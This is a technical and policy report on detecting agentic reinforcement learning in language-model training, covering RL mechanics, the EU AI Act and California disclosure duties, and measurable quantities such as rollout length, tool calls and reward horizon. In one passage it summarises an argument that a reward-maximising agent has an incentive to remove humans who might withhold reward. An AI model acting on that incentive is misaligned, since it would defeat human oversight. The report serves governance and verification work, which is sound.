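# Inspecting training runs and declared recipes for signs of agentic reinforcement learning

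## What agentic reinforcement learning is and what an inspector is asked to establish

A language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on examples. Most people first used language models as chat assistants, where the model answers a person's question and the person decides what to do with the answer. Developers now also sell agents, in which the model works through a task over many steps, searching the web, running programs or editing files. Companies began to market such agents at the end of 2024, according to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025).

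Some researchers want the law to let developers keep building AI tools but not autonomous agents, or at least not very capable ones. A government that adopted such a rule would have to check that developers complied, and one way is to inspect how they train their models. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning is the critical mechanism for turning planning, memory and tool use into robust agentic behaviour. They mean agentic reinforcement learning, in which a model acts over many steps in an environment, usually with tools, and the developer adjusts its weights according to a reward for the outcome. Such training leaves behind material that an inspector could examine, including datasets, code, logs and saved copies of the weights.

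### How developers train a language model

Training usually has three stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text, much of it from the web, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers, so the model learns to imitate those answers. Zhang and colleagues note that good answers are hard to obtain in quantity. This is one reason to add the third stage, reinforcement learning, which requires a way to score the model's outputs but no example answers.

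One step of reinforcement learning goes like this. The training program takes a task from a list and has the current model attempt it several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A scoring rule gives each rollout a number, the reward. The program then changes the weights so that rollouts with high rewards become more probable and rollouts with low rewards less so, and it moves on to the next tasks with the changed model. The direction of the change comes from the policy gradient:

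$$\nabla_{\theta} J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - b_x)\,\nabla_{\theta}\log \pi_{\theta}(y_i \mid x)\right]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward that the model earns with them. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta} J(\theta)$ is the direction in which that average rises fastest.
- $x$ is the task, and $\mathbb{E}_{x}$ is an average over tasks.
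- $N$ is the number of rollouts per task, $y_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, and $r_i$ is its reward.
- $\pi_{\theta}(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights, produces that rollout when given that task.
- $b_x$ is a baseline for the task, a score to compare against. Subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy.

Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A simple baseline is the average reward, here 0.25. Each right attempt then has a factor of 0.75 in the sum, and each wrong one has a factor of −0.25. If all 16 attempts had been right, every factor would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

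This is the formula for REINFORCE, a method from 1992. Newer methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) limit the size of each change or choose the baseline differently, but they build on the same formula.

### Three uses of one algorithm

Developers apply this step to different kinds of material. In preference training, people compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model then scores the rollouts. For checkable problems, a short program can score the rollouts, for example by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running tests on code. In multi-step training with tools, the model issues a command, software executes it and returns the result, and the model continues from there until the task ends. *A Practitioner's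 Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an example from a text adventure, in which the model writes "go south" and receives the reply that it is standing in front of a garden.

| | Preference training on single answers | Single-turn training on checkable problems | Multi-step training with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | A prompt; nothing changes | A problem and a rule for checking the answer | Software whose state changes as the model acts |
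| Length | One response | One response, sometimes a long one | Many turns of action and observation |
| Reward | Score from a reward model | Fixed rule, often 1 or 0 | Task completion, sometimes with points for progress |

Zhang and colleagues treat preference training and training on checkable problems as the same formal case, with a horizon of $T = 1$. The model receives one prompt and gives one response, and the episode ends. In agentic reinforcement learning, $T$ is greater than 1. The model can also take actions that query or change something outside its own text, and it observes only part of the state it acts on.

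The algorithm carries over because of a small piece of algebra. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) writes a multi-step attempt as a trajectory $\tau$. It opens with an instruction and a question. Then come the model's actions, numbered from $a_0$ to $a_k$, and after every action except the last stands an observation, the text that a tool returned. The probability of the whole trajectory is a product: the model's probability for each action times the environment's probability for each observation. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on the weights, so their gradient is zero and they drop out:

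$$\nabla_{\theta}\log p_{\theta}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{k}\nabla_{\theta}\log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is everything in the trajectory before action $a_t$. This sum takes the place of the single logarithm in the policy gradient, and with $k = 0$ the two are identical. So an inspector who finds PPO or GRPO in a developer's code has learned that the developer does reinforcement learning, and very little about which kind. (One common form of preference training, direct preference optimization, stands apart: it skips the rollouts and fits the weights directly to stored comparisons.)

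An inspector also can't tell from the reward alone whether training is agentic. In the trajectory example above, the model earns 1 if its final answer exactly matches the known one and 0 otherwise, and a developer might score a mathematics problem without tools the same way. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) and *SAPO* (2026) also describe training with one reward at the end of the attempt. These cases differ from the mathematics problem because a loop of actions and observations comes before the score. This loop lengthens the reward horizon, the number of steps between an action and the reward that gives it credit.

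Even "many steps" needs a definition. *Agent-R1* (2025) describes ordinary single-turn training token by token, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so a response of 4,000 tokens has 4,000 steps. Under that definition, a ban on multi-step training would cover nearly all reinforcement learning on language models. The rule has to count exchanges with something outside the model instead. It also has to set a limit on them, because a model that calls a calculator once before it answers has already taken two turns.

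### Who proposes such rules

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the most direct proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*. They worry about systems that plan over long horizons far more effectively than people do. An advanced system whose objective is to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if they might withhold that reward, and they extend this argument to long-term planning agents in general. They also think that testing is unlikely to uncover the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. Their core proposal is therefore that the law should prohibit developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. If they are right about testing, a regulator cannot rely on examining the finished system's behaviour, and evidence about how the developer made it becomes much more valuable.

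*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay whose current text also covers events of 2025, distinguishes tools from agents most explicitly. It places the worst risks where high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence meet, and it would allow "Tool AI" outside that intersection. The developer of a general, expert-level system without strong autonomy would only have to register it with a national authority before training. If the system also had strong autonomy, the developer would need prior approval of a safety and security plan. The essay also proposes strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, with a safe harbour for "passive" ones. To count as passive, a system must be very limited, even after modest modification, in its ability to take actions or complete complex multi-step tasks without direct human involvement. A training record with no signs of agentic reinforcement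 learning would support a claim of passivity but could not prove it. The essay concedes that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous, and it mentions "myopic" training, which would impair a model's ability to plan, as one possible approach.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that forbids any training run above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and counts reinforcement learning as training. For runs above $10^{22}$ operations (about a week of computing on 16 Nvidia H100 chips), the state must hand over all training code and data and an estimate of the computing before the run starts. Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, on site, after verifying that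 the code uses only methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist".

The draft lets a technical body decide what goes on that list. The body could in principle include the training of tools and leave out agentic reinforcement learning, but it would have to word the entry carefully. An entry that read only "GRPO" would cover training on both single-turn mathematics problems and week-long software projects.

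Other papers put the limit elsewhere. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring agency and setting a ceiling above which neither development nor deployment could continue. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) makes the clearest objection to looking at training at all. It would regulate agents by how far they operate autonomously, "regardless of how they are developed", arguing that an agent's actions are directly observable. The objection has some merit, because a developer can also produce an agent by imitation, without any reward, and a rule about reinforcement learning would miss it.

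But a rule about running a model has to apply everywhere someone runs it. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the treaty draft, points out that containing dangerous models after training would mean monitoring even small clusters of chips, and judges that not training them would take far fewer resources. Scher and colleagues likewise think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous.

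Together, the proposals suggest a rule that a developer may train language models for use as tools but may not use agentic reinforcement learning to turn them into autonomous agents. Cohen and colleagues want to prohibit a kind of system, and the treaty draft restricts computing and techniques. The rule targets agentic reinforcement learning, rather than the agents themselves, because an inspector can look for it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) stress that the methods they survey can check a rule only if someone can state it in terms of measurable properties of models, data and code, and that whether the measurable rule serves the original purpose is a separate question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that methods for avoiding hazardous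 capabilities are not always competitive in practice, which gives a developer a motive to cheat.

### Soundness and completeness

An inspection would normally start from a declared recipe, which is the developer's statement of the stages, data, rewards and computing used to train a model. The inspector has to establish whether what the recipe states is true (soundness) and whether it includes everything the rule covers (completeness).

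Baker and colleagues divide verification into two parts along much the same line, in a framework adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency's. For declared uses of computing, the inspector checks whether the developer produced the model as claimed and whether the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. The inspector also looks for undeclared uses, both in known data centres and in hidden ones. A cheat would pick whichever part is easiest to evade, so in their analysis the scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part.

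An inspector can test soundness one declared stage at a time, by asking for the data, the code and perhaps a partial rerun. These checks can't establish completeness, because they cover only what the developer chose to declare. To test completeness, the inspector needs an independent total, such as all the computing the developer's chips could have done, to compare with the sum of the declared stages.

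Small violations are hard to detect. Baker and colleagues study only computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months. Within that scope, they think a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data can be verified, but a rule about all of it may not be, because a developer could break it with little computing. A ban on agentic reinforcement learning applies to all of the training, so it may be hard to verify for the same reason.

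### An invented developer

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a developer declares a dense model with 100 billion parameters, meaning the model uses all 100 billion of its weights to process every token. The developer also declares three stages of training but omits a fourth.

| Stage | Declared? | Amount | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Text corpus | 10 trillion |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 1 million examples | Not stated |
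| Single-turn reinforcement learning | Yes | 2 million problems, 16 attempts each, 4,000 tokens per attempt | 128 billion |
| Multi-step reinforcement learning with tools | No | 200,000 tasks, 16 attempts each, 100,000 tokens per attempt | 320 billion |

Every line of the declaration is true, but the declaration is incomplete. An inspector could recount the problems, reread the fine-tuning examples and rerun part of the declared reinforcement learning without finding a false statement. If the developer also had to sign a statement that no other training took place, the omission would make that statement false. This might matter a good deal in court, but it would not make the omission easier to detect.

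The omission can look small or large depending on how it is measured. The hidden stage has a tenth as many tasks as the declared reinforcement learning but two and a half times as many tokens. It has 3.2% as many tokens as pre-training.

By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pre-training alone takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, close to the roughly $5 \times 10^{24}$ that Scher and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Their treaty would forbid the run regardless of what followed pre-training. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a cap of $10^{27}$ operations, which would allow the run, but the legal requirements would depend on the hidden stage. If the model is general and at expert level, the declared recipe suggests a system that the developer only has to register before training. The 200,000 missing tasks could make the system strongly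 autonomous, in which case the developer should have sought approval before training it.

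## What existing law makes developers disclose about training

The European Union requires the developer of a large language model to keep a written account of how it trained the model. A developer that had used agentic reinforcement learning would have to mention reinforcement learning in that account, but it could probably leave out the tools, the environments and the length of the attempts. State laws in the United States cover training methods even less and concentrate on how companies manage risk. The disclosures these laws require are the closest thing to a declared recipe that a regulator can demand today, though none of the laws forbids agentic reinforcement learning or was written to detect it.

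### The European documentation duty

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market under its own name. The European Commission explains these terms in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations. It remains the same model whatever the provider does to it after pre-training begins, even after release. The provider must keep the documentation up to date, so it can't avoid this duty by adding agentic training later.

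Annex XI of the Act lists what the provider must document, including the training methods, main design choices, data and computing. Reinforcement learning counts as a training method because Recital 97 lists it as one, and the European Commission (2025) quoted that recital when it consulted on the guidelines. The documentation stays confidential. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider gives it only on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office.

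The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, gives a clearer idea of the level of detail expected. (A company that hasn't signed the code must show that it complies in some other way.) One field covers the main stages of training, the techniques used and the objective, with a recommended length of 400 words. The sample entry describes two stages in three sentences: next-word prediction on a large corpus, then training on human preferences.

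At that level of detail, a developer could write that it "further trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes", which would cover both single-turn and agentic training. The closest item on the form to the reward is the objective, which the developer could presumably give as "completing tasks correctly". The form has no field for environments, tools used in training or the number of turns.

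An inspector might learn more from another field, where the provider describes the kinds of system that others can integrate the model into. The form gives autonomous systems as an example. A provider that advertises its model for autonomous systems but describes its training in one vague sentence gives the AI Office a reason to request more detail.

The Commission's guidelines mention tool use in a narrow setting. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and its provider then has further duties to assess and reduce risks. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies. The guidelines strongly advise a provider making this argument to submit any information that bears on capability, including training techniques and expected tool use. This is only advice, and the part about tool use concerns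 how people will use the model.

### The public summary of training content

Article 53 also requires each provider to publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the template, which covers every stage from pre-training to post-training. The template is organised by data source because its main purpose is to let copyright holders and others with legal rights find out what went into a model.

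Reinforcement learning appears in the template twice, as an example of AI feedback under synthetic data and as an example of human-generated data under other sources. Agentic reinforcement learning fits neither heading well, because the template defines synthetic data as the output of another AI model, whereas here the model generates its own trajectories and a program often scores them. The provider would probably have to report the task descriptions, but could describe them in general terms. The provider also gives the total amount of text only as a range, the middle option being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and may leave "dynamic datasets", which could well include rollouts, out of the estimate.

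The template requires more disclosure about distillation. A provider that trained its model on outputs from another company's general-purpose model has to name the other model if that model is on the market. So a developer that made an agent by copying the trajectories of a rival's agent would have to name the rival's model publicly, but wouldn't have to say that the outputs were trajectories. A developer that produced the same behaviour through its own reinforcement learning could publish a summary that gives no sign of that training.

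### The invented developer fills in the form

The developer from the hypothetical case used about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations for pre-training. Its model is therefore general-purpose but below the threshold at which systemic risk is presumed, although the Commission can still designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk. If the developer released the weights under a free and open-source licence, it could be exempt from the documentation duty. It would still have to publish the summary and have a copyright policy.

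If the developer keeps the weights private and signs the code, it has to state the training compute to two significant figures. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the total covers all compute that contributes directly to changes in the weights, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so the hidden stage clearly counts. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, the total is $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations with the hidden stage and $6.1 \times 10^{24}$ without it. National authorities receive only the order of magnitude, which is the same in both cases.

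| What the developer leaves out | Does it breach the duty? | Effect on the completed form |
|---|---|---|
| The entire fourth stage | Almost certainly | One stage is missing from the description |
| The computing for that stage | Yes | $6.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations instead of $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| The tokens from that stage | No, because the rounded figure is correct | $1.0 \times 10^{13}$ tokens either way |
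| The tools and the many turns, if it declares the stage simply as reinforcement learning | Probably not | None |
| The environments, the reward code and the length of the rollouts | No | None |

The developer might argue that the fourth stage was not a "main" stage because it used only about 3% of the compute. This would be a weak argument from a company that had listed a smaller reinforcement learning stage on the same form. The gap in the compute is harder to use against the developer, because the form accepts estimates and a 3% error would not look suspicious.

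Instead of lying, the developer could take the easier option of describing the third and fourth stages together as "reinforcement learning on problems with checkable outcomes" and including all the computing. On a plain reading of the form, this entry is true and complete, but the AI Office still can't tell that 320 billion tokens of training went toward teaching the model to work with tools. A rule against agentic reinforcement learning would need a form under which this entry would be incomplete.

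### When another company does the agentic training

The duty weakens further if someone else runs the fourth stage. A company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider itself only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test in the Commission's guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

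For the invented model, a third of the original training compute is about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The fourth stage uses about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$, so a customer could run it ten times without exceeding that threshold. The Commission can still assess the individual case, and a stage that turned a chat model into a capable agent seems a good candidate for a significant change, but a company that relied on the numerical test would have a reasonable defence.

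If a company neither knows nor can estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines instead set the threshold for a model without systemic risk at a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. The fourth stage used almost six times that amount. Whether the same training run makes a company a provider could therefore depend on how much the original developer had published about its model.

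Even a company that becomes a provider has to document only its own modification. This limit matters little to an inspector, who is interested in the modification. If a customer fine-tunes the model through the original provider's servers and never holds the weights, the Commission might conclude that the original provider made the modification. When a provider has another company train a model on its behalf, the guidelines treat the work as the provider's own.

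### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

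Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that under Article 91 the Commission can formally require any information it needs, beyond what the form covers, to check compliance with the duties on documentation and systemic risk. An incomplete or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, which also mentions access to source code.

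This gives the AI Office a way to obtain environments and reward code, mainly for models with systemic risk. Providers of these models have to assess dangerous capabilities, and the AI Office would struggle to judge those assessments without knowing which tasks the model was trained on. For a smaller model, the AI Office would have to explain why it needed the reward code to check a 400-word description.

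The Commission sent its first formal requests to more than thirty companies in late August 2026. A spokesman said they concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Mondaq's more detailed account, the questions about training concerned training data and copyright, and went to companies that had not published their summaries or joined the informal dialogues. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the recipients, as cash.ch reported in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Commission has asked about reinforcement learning.

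The AI Office also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for these systems it can inspect the company's premises and interview people there. This power could apply to a developer that sells an agent based on its own model.

Staff may be the tighter limit. Of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Commission is also building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Such tests would provide useful evidence of what a model can do, but little evidence of which stage of training produced that ability.

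### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, a total that expressly includes later reinforcement learning. Agentic training could push a developer over the threshold, but the law does not require the developer to publish the total or describe the training. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also report its intended uses, their assessments of catastrophic risk and how outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets. The invented developer is far below the threshold.

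In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a division of labour in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. California can still choose how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. If the state expected a framework to explain how a company decides whether to train for autonomy, SB 53 could produce some information about agentic reinforcement learning. Singer and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

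Another California law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026 and covers much smaller developers. It requires them to post a summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system, including their sources, approximate size and any use of synthetic data. The law treats fine-tuning as training but does not require developers to describe rewards or environments. Two other California bills are mainly about who checks developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have private bodies certify developers, and AB 1405 would set up a register of AI auditors.

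Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor who checks a company against its own safety framework would examine training methods only if the framework covered them.

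| Law | Training method | Environments or rewards | Computing | Recipient | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Yes, in general terms | Only the objective of the training | Yes; two significant figures on the form | AI Office, on request | AI Office can request more and evaluate the model |
| AI Act, public summary | Only where data sources reveal it | No | No | The public | AI Office can check that the provider completed the template correctly |
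| SB 53 (California) | No | No | Only as a threshold | The public and state authorities | No audit; Illinois' similar law adds one from 2028 |
| AB 2013 (California) | No | No | No | The public | None |

### How much a law should require

The Commission deliberately limited the detail in the public summary to protect commercially sensitive information, including exactly how providers train their models, and to spare providers, especially small companies, unnecessary work. Both concerns have some force for agentic reinforcement learning. Environments and scoring rules take a lot of work to build, and a rival that saw them would learn what to build next.

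Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, give a reason to doubt the argument from cost. They assessed five published summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and found that four met the Act's standard. Small teams had met it, while OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary by March 2026. They attribute the growing secrecy to competition and to developers' wish to avoid liability. However, their evidence concerns data sources, which are easier to describe than a reinforcement learning environment.

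The trade-secret argument against disclosure is much weaker for the confidential form than for the public summary, because the AI Office must protect what it receives. It is also weaker for simple facts than for code. A provider could state whether the model used tools during reinforcement learning, and for how many turns, without helping rivals much. These facts would distinguish the two kinds of training that the current form lets a developer describe in one sentence.

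## Quantities a developer could declare: rollout length, tool calls and reward horizon

A few numbers would usually be enough to distinguish agentic reinforcement learning from single-turn training. A developer could declare how long its rollouts were, how many tool calls they contained, how many environments it used and how far the rewards came after the actions they credited. Companies already publish some of these figures in technical reports, but they count them in different ways. A legally required declaration would need definitions precise enough that two auditors with the same logs would get the same number.

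### What to count

These definitions would settle most disagreements:

| Quantity | What the auditor counts |
|---|---|
| Rollout | Everything from the setup of a fresh task until the developer resets the environment, the working files and any memory |
| Tokens per rollout | Tokens that models generated and, separately, tokens that tools returned |
| Environment steps | Exchanges in which a model sends one or more actions and receives a response |
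| Tool calls | Every call, including parallel calls and calls by sub-agents |
| Wall-clock time | Time from setup to the final reward, with pauses listed separately |
| Distinct environments | Different sets of tools, with the numbers of starting states and tasks listed separately |
| Reward horizon | Environment steps from an action to the last reward that affects its credit |

The definition of a rollout matters most, because developers have good engineering reasons to split a long attempt into pieces. *AgentMath* (2025) trains a model to solve mathematics problems with tools and divides each attempt into segments, each with its own limits on tokens and tool calls. An unfinished attempt goes into a pool and continues in a later round, which makes training 2.2 to 2.5 times faster. Separate limits apply to the whole attempt, so a developer that declared only the segment limits would understate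 the attempt's length.

Compaction, in which software shortens the model's input when it grows too long and the model then carries on, causes a similar problem. In *FOCUS* (2026), compaction changes what the model sees but leaves the state of the task and the workspace intact. An auditor who read only the model's input would mistake one long task for several short conversations. The auditor would make the same mistake if the model wrote notes to a memory file and a new session started by reading them. Under the definition in the table, none of these breaks ends the rollout.

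The two token counts can differ widely for an agent that reads long web pages. Training programs often treat the two kinds of token differently. *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026), for example, excludes all tool output from the loss. A developer whose program does this could declare only the tokens the model learned from and believe the figure is complete.

The meaning of "step" is even less settled. In the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), an action can be either a generated token or a tool call. *LOGIGEN* (2026) counts user-agent rounds, agent messages and tool calls separately, because one round can contain several messages. In *Mind the Tool Failures*, the model can make several tool calls at once and receive all the results together. Five parallel calls then count as one environment step but five tool calls.

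Sub-agents widen the gap. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a main agent that learns to split a task among copies of a model and run them in parallel. Moonshot limits the length of an attempt in "critical steps":

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of stages, $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage $t$ (usually one), and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number sub-agent $i$ takes. Among the sub-agents in each stage, only the one that takes the most steps counts. If the main agent takes one step to launch 30 sub-agents and each takes 100 steps, the stage has 101 critical steps but 3,001 steps in total. Moonshot designed the measure to reward saving time, and it does that well, but it would be badly misleading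 as a declaration of how much the agents did.

Wall-clock time is the least useful of these quantities for a legal limit. *Heddle* (2026) describes how an agentic rollout alternates between generating text and waiting for tools, so the same rollout takes longer on slower chips or with a slower search engine. In the *AgentMath* system, an unfinished rollout may also wait in a pool.

Environments are hard to count. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek, gives a total of more than 1,800 distinct environments, which matches the 1,827 that the company generated automatically for tasks such as planning a trip. But the report also describes tens of thousands of executable environments for fixing software bugs. Both figures are defensible, though under the definition in the table, most of the software environments would probably count as one set of tools with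 many starting states.

### The reward horizon

Reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. The usual formula is the discounted return:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

In this formula, $T$ is the last step of the rollout, $r_{t+k}$ is the reward that arrives $k$ steps after action $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In an endless task, the weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is called the effective horizon and is 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$.

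Discounting reduces a reward's weight gradually, so the effective horizon is only a rough cutoff. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its full weight, and one 300 steps away has 5%. The horizon is also hard to interpret unless the developer states what counts as a step. A hundred steps might be a paragraph of text if the discount applies at every token, but could be an afternoon's work for a person if it applies at every exchange with a tool.

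Suppose now that the only reward, $R$, comes at the end and the developer doesn't discount it. Then $\gamma = 1$, and the return is the same for every action:

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}R = R$$

When $\gamma = 1$, the expression $1/(1-\gamma)$ is not finite, but the rollout still ends at step $T$. The first action is $T-1$ steps from its reward, so the horizon is in effect the whole rollout. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* works this way, giving every token in a response the same credit, so the first search query gets as much as the final answer. If a developer trains like this and declares the number of steps, also declaring the reward horizon gives no further information.

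The reward horizon adds information when the developer gives rewards during the rollout. If a program scores a 100-step task every 5 steps and each score credits only the 5 steps before it, the horizon is 5 steps. This is close to the "myopic" training that *Keep the Future Human* mentions. But if the developer credits each action with the undiscounted sum of all later scores, the first action still earns credit from the last score, and the horizon is 100 steps. An inspector therefore has to see how the code assigns credit as well as how often it gives rewards.

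A critic doesn't shorten the horizon either. PPO, the algorithm in the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report*, uses a second model, the critic, to estimate how well the attempt is going, which provides a learning signal at every token. The critic learns to predict later rewards, so the horizon should run to those rewards, even though a developer might describe the per-token signal as immediate feedback.

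The memory file is a harder case because twenty sessions of 5 steps, each with its own reward, could together make up a 100-step task with a horizon of 5. This training wouldn't reward the model for leaving notes that help later sessions, so it may produce a weaker long-term planner than training with one reward at the end. But it would still train the model to work through a long task part by part. A rule would need to limit both rollout length and horizon.

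### What developers have published

| Source | Published figures | What an inspector would still need |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 85,267 agent tasks of four kinds; 1,827 generated environments | Steps and tool calls per rollout, which the account of these tasks doesn't give |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | In tests, up to 15 or 100 steps for the main agent and 50 or 100 for each sub-agent | The same limits for training, and the number of sub-agents |
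| Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) | An average of 23 reasoning steps and more than 200 web addresses per task | The spread around the average, and figures for training |
| *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* | Up to 128 actions per rollout in training | How many rollouts came near the limit |
| *ToolAnchor* (2026) | Up to 100 turns per rollout in training; maximum response length of 10,000 | Whether the length limit applies to a turn or to the whole rollout |

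The figures are hard to compare because some are limits and others are averages, and some describe training while others describe the finished product. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Deep Research Overview* also reports that its research agent plans an average of 74 search keywords per task. If an auditor counted each keyword as a tool call, the total would be three times the number of reasoning steps.

Even a detailed list of settings can mislead. If the length limit in *ToolAnchor* applies to the whole rollout, a model that uses all 100 turns can average only 100 tokens per turn. If it applies to each turn, the same model could write a million tokens in total. *ToolAnchor* also lists 3,000 rollouts, with 32 prompts per batch and 16 samples per prompt. "Rollout" here probably means a round of 512 attempts (32 × 16), which would bring the full schedule to about 1.5 million attempts.

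Before the final round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models, including ones for agentic coding, agentic search and general agentic tasks. It then used their outputs as training data for the main model. A declaration that covered only the main model's rollouts would leave out the specialists' reinforcement learning, so the developer should have to declare the same quantities for every model whose outputs it used in training.

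*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) criticizes the developers of Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax M2 for neither releasing the synthetic data on which they base their agentic reinforcement learning nor describing in detail how they made it. This is slightly unfair to DeepSeek, which explains its procedure step by step and prints an example task. Still, an inspector couldn't determine the length of a rollout from that explanation.

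### Testing possible limits

A legal limit should catch the agentic training in these reports and leave tool-free reasoning alone. None of the simple candidates does this perfectly.

| Candidate limit | What it would wrongly catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens per rollout | Long reasoning without tools | Agents that write little at each step |
| 20 environment steps by the model in training | Mathematics with many short calculations | A main agent that delegates its work |
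| 20 tool calls by all agents together | The same calculations | Agents that finish a task in 20 calls or fewer |
| Reward horizon of 20 environment steps | The same calculations | Long tasks with a separate reward for each part |

The token limit fails most clearly. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained only on reasoning data, writes an average of 77,000 tokens per answer on programming contest problems, compared with 42,000 for the standard DeepSeek-V3.2. Agentic rollouts on software tasks often reach tens of thousands of tokens, according to *WAR* (2026), so any token limit low enough to catch these agents would also catch a model that only reasons at length.

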